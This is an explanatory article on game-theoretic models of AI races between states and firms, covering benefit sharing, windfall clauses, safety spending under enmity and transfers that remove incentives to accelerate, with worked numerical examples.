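# Game-theoretic models of benefit sharing and the incentives to race for or attack advanced AI projects

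## The choice between joining, racing and striking

In the study of competition over artificial intelligence, benefit sharing is a bargain between states in which the leader in building a very powerful AI system gives a rival part of what the system yields, and the rival gives up building its own. The leader may share money, use of the system, technical knowledge or a say in running the project. Instead of joining, the rival can race, hoping to finish first, or strike, which means deliberately delaying or destroying the leader's project, covertly or openly. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to work out how large the promised share must be, and how believable the promise, for joining to be better than both alternatives.

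States might consider the more violent options because the stakes are so high. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Whoever builds it first could gain markets, influence over standards and a military advantage. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the loser could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with AI-powered dominance, so a state that falls behind in mid-race has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Analysts dispute whether a state could disable a rival's AI without setting off a full-scale war. The doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each side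 deters the other's bid for dominance by threatening sabotage, assumes that it could. Most of this literature treats the United States as the leader and China as the follower, but the algebra does not depend on which country leads.

### Payoffs, equilibria and patience

A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a player. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If winning the race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.2, a state with a 30 per cent chance of winning has an expected value from racing of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A risk-neutral state values racing the same as a guaranteed payoff of 0.44. Risk neutrality is a strong assumption, since a government that dreads losing might well settle for a guaranteed 0.35.

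A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because each driver does best to keep left when the others do.

Abraham and colleagues put two identical countries into a game of this kind. Each picks a baseline pace of development or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. If both pick the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to some x below one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c when AGI arrives, which stands for accidents, misuse or war. With x = 0.25, a winner's payoff of 1 and a loser's payoff of 0.2, their formulas give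 these results:

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Own payoff if c = 0.1 | Own payoff if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At c = 0.1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a higher payoff whether the rival shows restraint (0.7 against 0.6) or accelerates (0.5 against 0.3), so both accelerate and get 0.5, although mutual restraint would have given each 0.6. At c = 0.3 it is a coordination game. Each side's best response is now to match the other, so both restraining and both accelerating are equilibria, and the difficulty is trusting the other side to aim for the better one. The game changes from one type to the other when c equals (0.5 − x) times the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, here 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Giving the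 loser a share weakens the temptation to accelerate by narrowing that gap.

In the bottom two rows, c is subtracted from the payoffs of both of a country's options, so the size of the shared disaster does not affect its choice once the rival is accelerating. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a model of a race already under way on this cancellation and concludes that a bigger catastrophe does not deter the racers, whereas splitting the prize can. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still decide whether to start racing.

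Repeated play can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two countries played the c = 0.1 game every year, each keeping to the baseline until the other accelerates and then accelerating forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Whether this works depends on the discount factor, which is the weight a player gives to next period's payoff. At 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. A country that accelerates first gains 0.1 once and loses 0.1 in every following year, so any country with a discount factor above 0.5 does better by keeping to the baseline. This model fits AGI awkwardly because AGI arrives once and the game then stops. Abraham and colleagues allow for this by giving each round some chance of being the last. The higher that chance, the less the threat of later punishment deters a country from accelerating.

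### The conditions for a deal

Choosing whether to join, race or strike is more complicated than choosing a pace, so describing it takes a few symbols. The prize, meaning everything the winner of the race would gain, equals 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Share: the fraction of the prize that the leader promises to the follower |
| h | Credibility: the probability that the leader delivers the share; otherwise the leader keeps it |
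| p | The follower's probability of winning if both race |
| L | Loser's payoff: what a state gets if its rival wins and shares nothing |
| D, J | The probability that the AI causes a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone, in a race (D) and in a joint project (J) |
| q, k | The probability that a strike achieves its delay, and its cost to the attacker, retaliation included |

The leader is the state more likely to win, so p is below one half. A follower that joins escapes catastrophe with probability 1 − J. It then receives s if the leader keeps the promise and L if the leader breaks it, since a cheated partner is no better off than a beaten rival. A follower that races escapes catastrophe with probability 1 − D and then either wins 1 or gets L. Joining is worth at least as much as racing when

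(1 − J)(hs + (1 − h)L) ≥ (1 − D)(p + (1 − p)L).

For the strike, write p′ for the follower's chance of winning after a successful strike has set the leader back. Before the attack, the follower's overall chance is P = qp′ + (1 − q)p. If the race then resumes with the same disaster risk, joining is worth at least as much as striking when

(1 − J)(hs + (1 − h)L) ≥ (1 − D)(P + (1 − P)L) − k.

Only the larger of the two right-hand sides matters, because it is the follower's outside option, the best it can secure without an agreement. Subtracting one from the other shows that striking beats racing when (1 − D)(1 − L)q(p′ − p) exceeds k. The factor 1 − L means that a state gains less from striking when losing the race is less bad.

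The leader has to want the deal too. It gives up s only when it delivers, so its side of the bargain is

(1 − J)(1 − hs) ≥ (1 − D)(1 − p + pL).

That right-hand side applies if the follower would race after talks failed. If the follower would strike instead, P replaces p and the leader also subtracts the damage it expects to suffer, which makes it more willing to share benefits. A leader that could profitably strike first would also have to compare the deal with striking.

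The bargaining range is the set of shares that both sides prefer to their outside options. If the alternative is a race and the loser gets nothing (L = 0), the follower needs hs to be at least p(1 − D)/(1 − J), and the leader will offer a share of at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − D)/(1 − J). The distance between these limits is (D − J)/(1 − J), so the range exists only because joining reduces the risk of catastrophe. With p = 0.3, D = 0.2, J = 0.1 and a promise that is certain to be kept, any share from about 0.27 to 0.38 suits both sides. If joining makes nobody safer, the range shrinks to a single point, where the follower's expected share equals its chance of winning. Because a leader cannot promise more than the whole prize, no share is large enough once h falls below p(1 − D)/(1 − J).

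Better prospects for the loser of a race reduce the incentive to strike, but they also make agreement harder by leaving less to bargain over. A race that ends without catastrophe gives the two states a total of 1 + L, while a joint project whose leader keeps the promise gives them only 1. Even if the leader is certain to keep the promise, a deal therefore requires 1 − J to be at least (1 − D)(1 + L).

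*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a different scale, in which continued cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth a multiple of that, and a catastrophe is again worth 0 to both sides. If winning is worth 2, cooperation is worth half as much as winning, which corresponds to a share of one half. If the other side would detect a violation quickly, the first state to defect has roughly an even chance of winning. Assuming the loser gets nothing, defection is then worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as cooperation, before accounting for catastrophe. Any risk of catastrophe therefore makes cooperation the better choice. Slow detection raises the defector's chance of winning and can make defection the better choice.

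### What a leader can share

The symbol s covers several kinds of benefit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, skilled people, training methods), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) adds security guarantees and a role in the leader's decisions. It also separates sharing benefits from sharing power, which means making concessions that change the relative strength of the two states. Justen admits that this distinction is blurry, since enough money, given irrevocably, also gives the recipient power.

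Money fits the algebra most closely, because the leader loses exactly what the follower receives. Money also has the worst credibility problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a leader that would like to pay a follower to stay out of the race. The leader will make regular payments only while it fears that the follower might return. Once its lead is large enough to remove that threat, it stops paying, and a follower that foresees this refuses the deal at the outset. A lump sum fails because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

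Sharing technical knowledge avoids this problem because the leader cannot take it back. A follower that has learned from the leader can still resume the race if the leader reneges, and that threat keeps h from falling. But the same knowledge raises p, which increases the share the follower can demand. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. In Stafford and Trager's model, when the rewards of supremacy are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

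Sharing access to models falls somewhere between sharing money and sharing knowledge, depending on the terms. A leader can let others send requests to a model that stays on its own computers, and can monitor, slow down or cut off their access at any time. This adds little to p and leaves the follower dependent on the leader's goodwill. Handing over the model itself is far harder to undo. It also doesn't fit the idea of dividing a fixed pie because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, software costs nothing to copy and one country's use takes nothing from another's. But the computers that run the software are scarce. A country with the best model but 10,000 times less computing power than its rival has gained very little, so Goldstein and Salib want the two sponsors of their proposed joint laboratory to split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

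Voting rights over the project matter mainly through their effect on h. A partner that can block a decision or switch off a data centre has some leverage over a leader tempted to keep all the benefits.

### Who proposes sharing, and to whom

Much of the case for benefit sharing concerns poorer countries and is unrelated to races, and the strategic case is a smaller part of the GovAI report. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise of a share makes losing seem less bad, so a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky winner-takes-all contest. They mainly consider non-frontier states. For a competitor such as China, they consider only restricted, conditional sharing by an extremely dominant United States, meant to reassure the competitor that the United States would respect its basic interests. They expect such sharing to face greater political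 and security obstacles.

Justen argues that benefits alone might not persuade Beijing to stop its most advanced development at Washington's request. China could fear that the United States would defect and keep the technology for itself, and at a time of high tension it might prefer to attack American data centres first. In the notation above, a low h makes joining worthless but leaves striking as an option. Justen lists treaties, inspections, assets in escrow and small reversible steps as remedies, but concedes that they may all fail if advanced AI lets the leader break its commitments with almost no consequences.

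Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a specific division of benefits. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, the other founding members would hold 15 per cent, and all the founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Countries that stay outside but stop training the most advanced models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use AI against their sovereignty, and some equity. The stated purpose is to discourage theft of models, racing and brinkmanship. However, these countries would share only 10 per cent of the equity, half of it split evenly and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive less than 1 per cent unless it joined and bought more. For a follower with any serious chance of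 winning the race, nearly all the incentive to stop would therefore have to come from the other benefits.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to the forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, the deal's central mechanism is that the parties let each other see all their AI research, which amounts to sharing knowledge on the largest possible scale. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is least likely to grant, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. The objection is sound in terms of the bargaining range, because inspection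 can raise h but cannot close the gap between a leader who will give up 0.2 and a follower who needs 0.4.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) raises a different worry, that strategic sharing led by the United States would entrench American dominance. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) assumes that China will refuse any agreement on the pace of development that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to reach a mutual deal. A threat changes the right-hand side of the follower's condition by making refusal worse for the follower.

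## How a share for the loser changes spending on safety

In the conditions for a deal, the probability of catastrophe in a race, D, was a fixed number. In practice, D depends partly on how much the racers spend on precautions. Promising the loser a share can change that spending even if nobody leaves the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of this effect that several later papers extend. It first appeared as a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in a journal in 2016.

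### A race decided by capability and caution

In the model, n teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level z, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability z and causes a disaster with probability 1 − z, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by taking fewer precautions. When μ is close to 0, a team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than its rivals, so in equilibrium no team takes any.

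If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets the loser's payoff, L = 1 − e. A disaster gives everyone 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. The winner's advantage W in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) plays the same role as e.

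Risk in the model depends on what the teams know about each other, and the simplest case is the one in which all capabilities are public. Call the gap between the two most capable teams g. If the leader picks safety level z, the follower can overtake it only by going below z − g. Overtaking is then worth just under z − g to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)z. The follower lets the leader win as long as

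(1 − e)z ≥ z − g, which means z ≤ g/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses g/e, or 1 if the gap g is at least as large as e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and also derives the follower's choice, which is 1 − e times the leader's. When the gap is smaller than e, these choices make the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it added any more safety.

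Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower could get about 0.2 by overtaking and would get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.8.

### Why a share works like lower enmity

Suppose that the loser would otherwise get nothing (e = 1) and that both teams promise to give the loser a fraction s of the prize if they win, keeping 1 − s. This reduces the difference between winning and losing, which is the teams' only reason to cut corners on safety. The follower accepts defeat when sz ≥ (1 − s)(z − g), and the leader's safety rises to g(1 − s)/(1 − 2s), again with a maximum of 1. The teams behave exactly as if enmity had dropped from 1 to (1 − 2s)/(1 − s), which is 0.75 for a share of one fifth, 0.5 for a share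 of one third and 0 for an equal split.

A leader can gain by making this promise. With a gap of 0.5 and no sharing, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0. If it promises one third of the prize, it can choose complete safety, which leaves it with 0.67 and the follower with 0.33. More generally, a share of (1 − g)/(2 − g) is just enough for complete safety, and the leader gains from promising it at any gap below 1. As in the conditions for a deal, the expected share hs has to reach this level. At a gap of 0.5 and h = 0.4, the promised share must be 0.83, and once h is below one third, no promise is enough.

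*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) derives the same factor, 1 − 2s, in a model of when to deploy. In that model, a team prefers to deploy first once the AI's value exceeds I/((1 − 2s)π), where I is the cost of entering and π is the probability that the safety research has succeeded. If this threshold is below the value at which deployment breaks even, there is a "Suicide Region" in which teams rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Any expected damage creates such a region if the loser gets no share, but if the loser gets a quarter, the formulas give one only when the expected damage exceeds half the entry cost.

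Besides giving the loser a share, Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. Sharing technology has a drawback in their model, because it can also narrow the gap. If it halves both enmity, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the gap, from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

Payments can also do only so much to reduce enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two causes, existing hostility between states and the size of the power shift that the technology would bring. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany, and no share of the proceeds would have removed that difference. They also doubt that states can bargain over how to divide the result of such a race, since the winner may gain so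 much power so suddenly. If they are right, e depends mostly on the technology and the rivals, and a promise to share can do little to lower it.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating much of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The proposal was mainly a response to concerns about unemployment and inequality. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a pledge to the race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

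In their version the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than money of their own, and donation enmity, w, measures by how much. A firm with w = 0.2 values a donated prize at 0.8. If the AI works, the winner's payoff is therefore 1 − τw and the loser's is (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w). Only the ratio of the two affects how the firms race, so the clause is equivalent to replacing e with an effective enmity of

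e′ = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

The leader's safety becomes g/e′, capped at 1. Firms join if 1 − τw times their expected payoff in a race with enmity e′ is at least their expected payoff without the clause.

In the early version of the clause, firms decide before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues illustrate it with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, a race that is neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. For two firms, when μ is at least e, the average disaster risk over all possible gaps is e/μ − e²/(3μ²). Without a pledge, the risk is 0.25 − 0.021 = 0.229, so the probability of safety is 0.771. If there is no disaster, a firm gets 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.771 = 0.578.

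If both firms pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the value of the prize to the winner falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and effective enmity falls to 0.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.278. Disaster risk drops to 0.1389 − 0.0064 = 0.1325. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.861 × 0.868 = 0.672, so each firm gains by joining. The same formulas give the other rows below.

| Pledge (τ) | Donation enmity (w) | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff |
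|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 22.1% | 0.586 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 21.2% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 13.2% | 0.672 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 15.7% | 0.527 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.800 |

The firms would refuse the clause in the fifth row. It makes the race safer, but the money goes to causes they like no better than a rival's victory, and they lose more from the donation than they gain from the lower risk. Whether firms would accept a clause therefore depends on who receives the money as well as on the amount.

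A pledge of the whole prize brings effective enmity down to 0 and removes the risk of disaster. Each firm then gets 1 − w for certain, where w is its donation enmity, so it joins if w is no higher than 1 minus its payoff without the clause. Here that limit is 0.42. A more dangerous race lowers the payoff without a clause, so firms will join even if they like the causes less. If enmity is 1 instead of 0.5, disaster risk without a clause is 42 per cent, the expected payoff is only 0.29, and the limit rises to 0.71. With five firms and enmity back at 0.5, the risk is 45 per cent and the limit is 0.67. To avoid that risk, the five firms would give everything to causes they like less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to join, since the clause might fail or turn out weaker than planned.

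Part of this readiness comes from both firms enjoying the same donation, which they would do even without any danger. If μ is so large that disasters almost never happen, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 expect only 0.75 each, so they would still pledge everything to causes with a donation enmity of up to 0.25. A donated prize that each firm values at 0.75 is worth 1.5 to the pair, as much as a winner's 1 plus a loser's 0.5. When neither side values the other's gains, money paid to a rival benefits only the rival, so a direct payment can leave both better off only by making the race safer.

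In the late version, firms negotiate once everyone's capabilities are public. Bova and colleagues show that any clause that suits the leader also suits the others. If the leader would choose safety z without a clause, the smallest pledge that produces complete safety is (1 − z)/(1 − wz), where w is the donation enmity. With a gap of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and donation enmity of 0.2, z is 0.4 and the pledge has to be 0.65. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.70. With the same enmities but a gap of 0.45, the leader would already choose a safety level of 0.9 and needs to pledge only 0.12. If the race is not already completely safe, the leader prefers some clause to none whenever w is at most 1/(1 + z), which is always true when w is 0.5 or less.

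### Staying in the clause and paying up

A leader that would accept some late clause may still want to get rid of the one it signed earlier, so Bova and colleagues are too quick to infer from the late version that early pledges are credible. They reason that firms that know their capabilities are often readier to sign than firms that do not, and so should have no reason to back out in the middle of the race. But in the worked case with a pledge of one half, the leader can never get more than 0.9 under the clause, and it would get more than that without the clause whenever the gap in capabilities exceeds 0.45. Two capabilities drawn between 0 and 2 are that far apart with probability (1.55/2)², or about 60 per cent, so the leader would want to leave more often than not.

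These departures would do little damage to safety, because nearly all of the leaders who want to leave are so far ahead that they would take complete precautions anyway. If they all left before choosing their safety levels, disaster risk would rise only from 13.2 to 13.4 per cent. But the donations would disappear, so the departures would mainly harm O'Keefe and colleagues' aim of spreading the wealth.

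A separate problem is that the winner may refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues call this the largest concern but do not model it. When payment is due, the AI has already worked and the winner's safety choices are in the past. Paying reduces the winner's payoff from 1 to 0.9, so any winner with a donation enmity above 0 does better by keeping the money. If the firms expect the winner to pay with probability h, hτ replaces τ in the formulas. In the worked case, the disaster risk is 18.4 per cent at h = 0.5 and returns to 22.9 per cent at h = 0. Bova and colleagues argue that firms gain so much from a clause that they have a powerful incentive to find ways of committing themselves. This explains why firms would want a binding commitment, but the model includes no way to enforce one.

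Contract law may not be enough either. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can prevent some evasion but concede that the clause probably can't stop deliberate refusal on its own. The forum post *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, reviews the remedies in English law. A court may dismiss the lost windfall as "remote speculation" when it calculates damages. It will not order a developer to keep a promise if the other side gave nothing in return, and it will not undo a sale of the technology to a buyer who acted in good faith. For a developer close to success, breaking the contract would usually be cheaper, because keeping it means definitely paying a tenth of profits above a set level, while breaking it means only some chance of paying at most that much plus legal fees. The post suggests pledging shares instead of profits, because courts treat some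 shares as unique and are more willing to order their transfer. Governments can't count on even this much protection.

The expected cost of keeping the promise also grows as success becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 gives up about $650 million in expected present value by signing. A firm certain of those profits gives up about $65 billion.

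Actual pledges are much smaller than the one in the worked case. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If both firms in the worked case pledged 5 per cent of the prize, disaster risk would fall by less than one percentage point. Anthropic's fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so no competitor has a claim on it. Pollard and Grantham-Philips's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries of such plans, which leaves w unknown. Even the original proposal is milder than the worked case, because its highest rate, 50 per cent, applies only to profits above a tenth of gross world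 product. A firm with profits of $5 trillion in 2060 would owe just under 10 per cent of them, and one whose profits equalled gross world product would owe 47 per cent.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Bova and colleagues design the clause to take effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from being the only ones to pay, but it also lets any single firm block the clause. A leader that knows it is ahead may not need to wait for the others. With the same gap of 0.2, enmity at 0.5 and donation enmity at 0.2, both firms benefit if the leader alone pledges half the prize. Losing becomes more attractive to the follower, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.57, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51. If both firms pledge, the safety level rises to 0.72 and the leader's payoff to 0.65.

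The large effects also depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a contest in which luck matters. Their parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead affects the result, and the original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. For two equally capable states that know each other's strength, the payoffs in the new model imply a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1, where e is enmity. In the original model, such rivals take no precautions unless enmity is exactly 0. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, they choose a safety level of 0.8, and the pledge in the worked case would raise it to 1. At the same enmity, with m = 4 or less, they would take complete precautions without any pledge. A share can therefore add only a little safety to a race that depends mostly on luck.

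In very decisive races, by contrast, small concessions achieve little. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such races can be extremely dangerous even when enmity is low. In the original model with two teams and μ = 0.72, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces disaster risk from 76 to 53 per cent, and cutting it from 0.5 to 0 eliminates the risk. Making a winner-takes-all race reasonably safe would therefore require giving the loser a generous share.

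If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, every racer has less reason to be careful, because part of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. Suppose the winner and the loser contribute equally to the overall risk. In the version where states know nobody's capability, including their own, equilibrium safety is then lower by a fraction e/2, where e is the level of enmity, unless complete safety is already optimal. The reduction is 25 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and 14 per cent at 0.278, so sharing is more useful here than in the original model.

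A disaster might also harm one side more than the other. If the follower would suffer only four fifths of the harm, the leader's safety limit falls from g/e to 0.8g/e, and enmity has to fall by a fifth to restore the limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to worry less about disasters than democracies do. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against such an autocracy than against another democracy, so the autocracy's lower concern makes both sides less careful.

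In all these models, the racers choose their safety level once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. In their model, low risk sustains endless racing but high risk rules it out, so danger can restrain competitors even without a payment to the loser.

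The windfall model does not allow attacks. A follower that is far behind loses, and a wide gap is the safest situation because the leader can take complete precautions and still win. If attacks were possible, a follower with little chance of winning might have the most to gain from sabotage. Lower enmity, which means a higher L, would also weaken its incentive to attack, but a share just large enough to make the leader careful may be too small to deter the follower.

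## When sharing removes the incentive to speed up

Giving the loser a share of the benefits can affect how fast countries develop AI, as well as how careful they are. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two identical countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The model can be used to calculate how large the loser's share must be to remove the incentive to accelerate.

A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first, and B is the payoff to the other country. As before, c is the cost to both if either accelerates, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline beats an accelerating rival.

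Against a restrained rival, a country can expect 0.5A + 0.5B from the baseline and (1 − x)A + xB − c from accelerating. Accelerating is better, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the gain from accelerating (the left side) is smaller than c, the game is a coordination game and mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

### The size of the transfer

Abraham and colleagues do not include payments between the countries, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that whoever wins pays the loser t. The winner then has A − t and the loser B + t, so the gap shrinks by 2t. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when

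t > (A − B)/2 − c/(1 − 2x).

Suppose A = 100, B = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 10. Without a transfer, accelerating gains 0.2 × 90 = 18 and costs 10, so both countries accelerate. A transfer of 20 leaves the winner with 80 and the loser with 30. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 50 = 10, which equals the cost, so any transfer above 20 makes restraint possible. The table gives the expected payoffs for two larger transfers.

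| Own pace | Rival's pace | No transfer | Transfer of 25 | Transfer of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 63 | 53 | 49 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 27 | 37 | 41 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The first row is the same in every column because each country is as likely to make the transfer as to receive it. Before the race, neither country therefore expects to gain or lose from the promise on average, but afterward the winner loses the full amount by keeping it.

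The necessary transfer is sensitive to x and c, as the next table shows for the same values of A and B.

| Slower country's chance (x) | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.75 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 32.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The countries need no transfer if speed barely affects who wins or if the shared cost is high. If speed nearly decides the race and the cost is low, they need a nearly equal split, which here means a transfer close to 45. Raising the stakes doesn't change the fraction required if A, B and c grow in proportion. When all three are ten times larger, the transfer has to be 200 out of 1,000.

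Credibility matters here as it does in the conditions for a deal. If the winner pays with probability h, the expected transfer ht must exceed 20 to remove the incentive to speed up. Even a promised equal split falls short once h drops below 0.44.

### Why both countries may still speed up

If a country expects its rival to speed up, c no longer affects its choice, and it does better by speeding up too whenever A exceeds B. Both countries speeding up therefore remains an equilibrium after any transfer that leaves winning better than losing.

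With a larger transfer, a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back. It does better to hold back if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by c. At a transfer of 25 the gain is 8, so the country has to be more than 80 per cent confident. At 35 the gain is 4, so it has to be more than 40 per cent confident. A transfer only slightly above 20 would work only if each country were almost certain that the other would hold back, which is not the case for the United States and China.

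A country that accelerated and won must also owe the transfer. If a violation released both sides from the deal, accelerating alone would again be worth 63 and the promise would have no effect. Under a better rule, the winner would pay any loser that kept to the baseline, even if the winner itself had accelerated, and would pay nothing to a loser that accelerated. In the worked example, a transfer above 11.4 would then make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and one above 25.7 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. But someone would have to prove who had accelerated, and then collect from a country that had just built AGI by breaking the agreement.

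Whether mutual acceleration persists also depends on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that could change the game. If the second country to accelerate added a further cost of 5 to each side, a transfer above 32.5 would make restraint the better choice in every case.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines the same assumption in a game about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI. Starting the process is worth 1 to the party that starts it and nothing to the other, and both suffer the expected damage. If the damage from two processes adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when each process does damage of 0.75. When each does damage of 1.5, neither party would start even if the other did. If two processes are no riskier than one, perhaps because such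 AI either always ends humanity or never does, damage of 1.5 gives a coordination game, in which each party would start only if the other did. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too.

Suppose a party that starts the process owes the other a fraction of its benefit. If each process does 0.75 of damage and the damage adds up, any fraction above a quarter makes restraint the better choice whatever the other party does. If the damage is 1.5 whether one or both parties start, only handing over the entire benefit would remove the bad equilibrium. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, so sharing may encourage restraint more than the RAND model implies.

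### A race over many rounds

In Abraham and colleagues' version with many rounds, each round passes without AGI with probability y, and the countries then collect an interim return from ordinary AI. Call this return R for each country if both hold back, F for a country that accelerates alone, and G for each if both accelerate. If the countries must choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

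(1 − y)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < y(R − F).

In the worked example, the square bracket equals 18 − 10 = 8. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, then y = 0.9, and restraint has to return about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. This seems unlikely, since faster progress would normally give a country better AI to sell and use. If F is higher than R by 1, the transfer from the final prize has to be above 42.5, which is almost an equal split. If F is higher by more than about 1.1, even an equal split of the prize is not enough, and the countries would have to share the interim returns as well.

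Restraint is easier to sustain when the countries can respond to each other. Under a grim trigger, the condition is

(1 − y)(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < [y/(1 − y)] × [R − (1 − y)F − yG].

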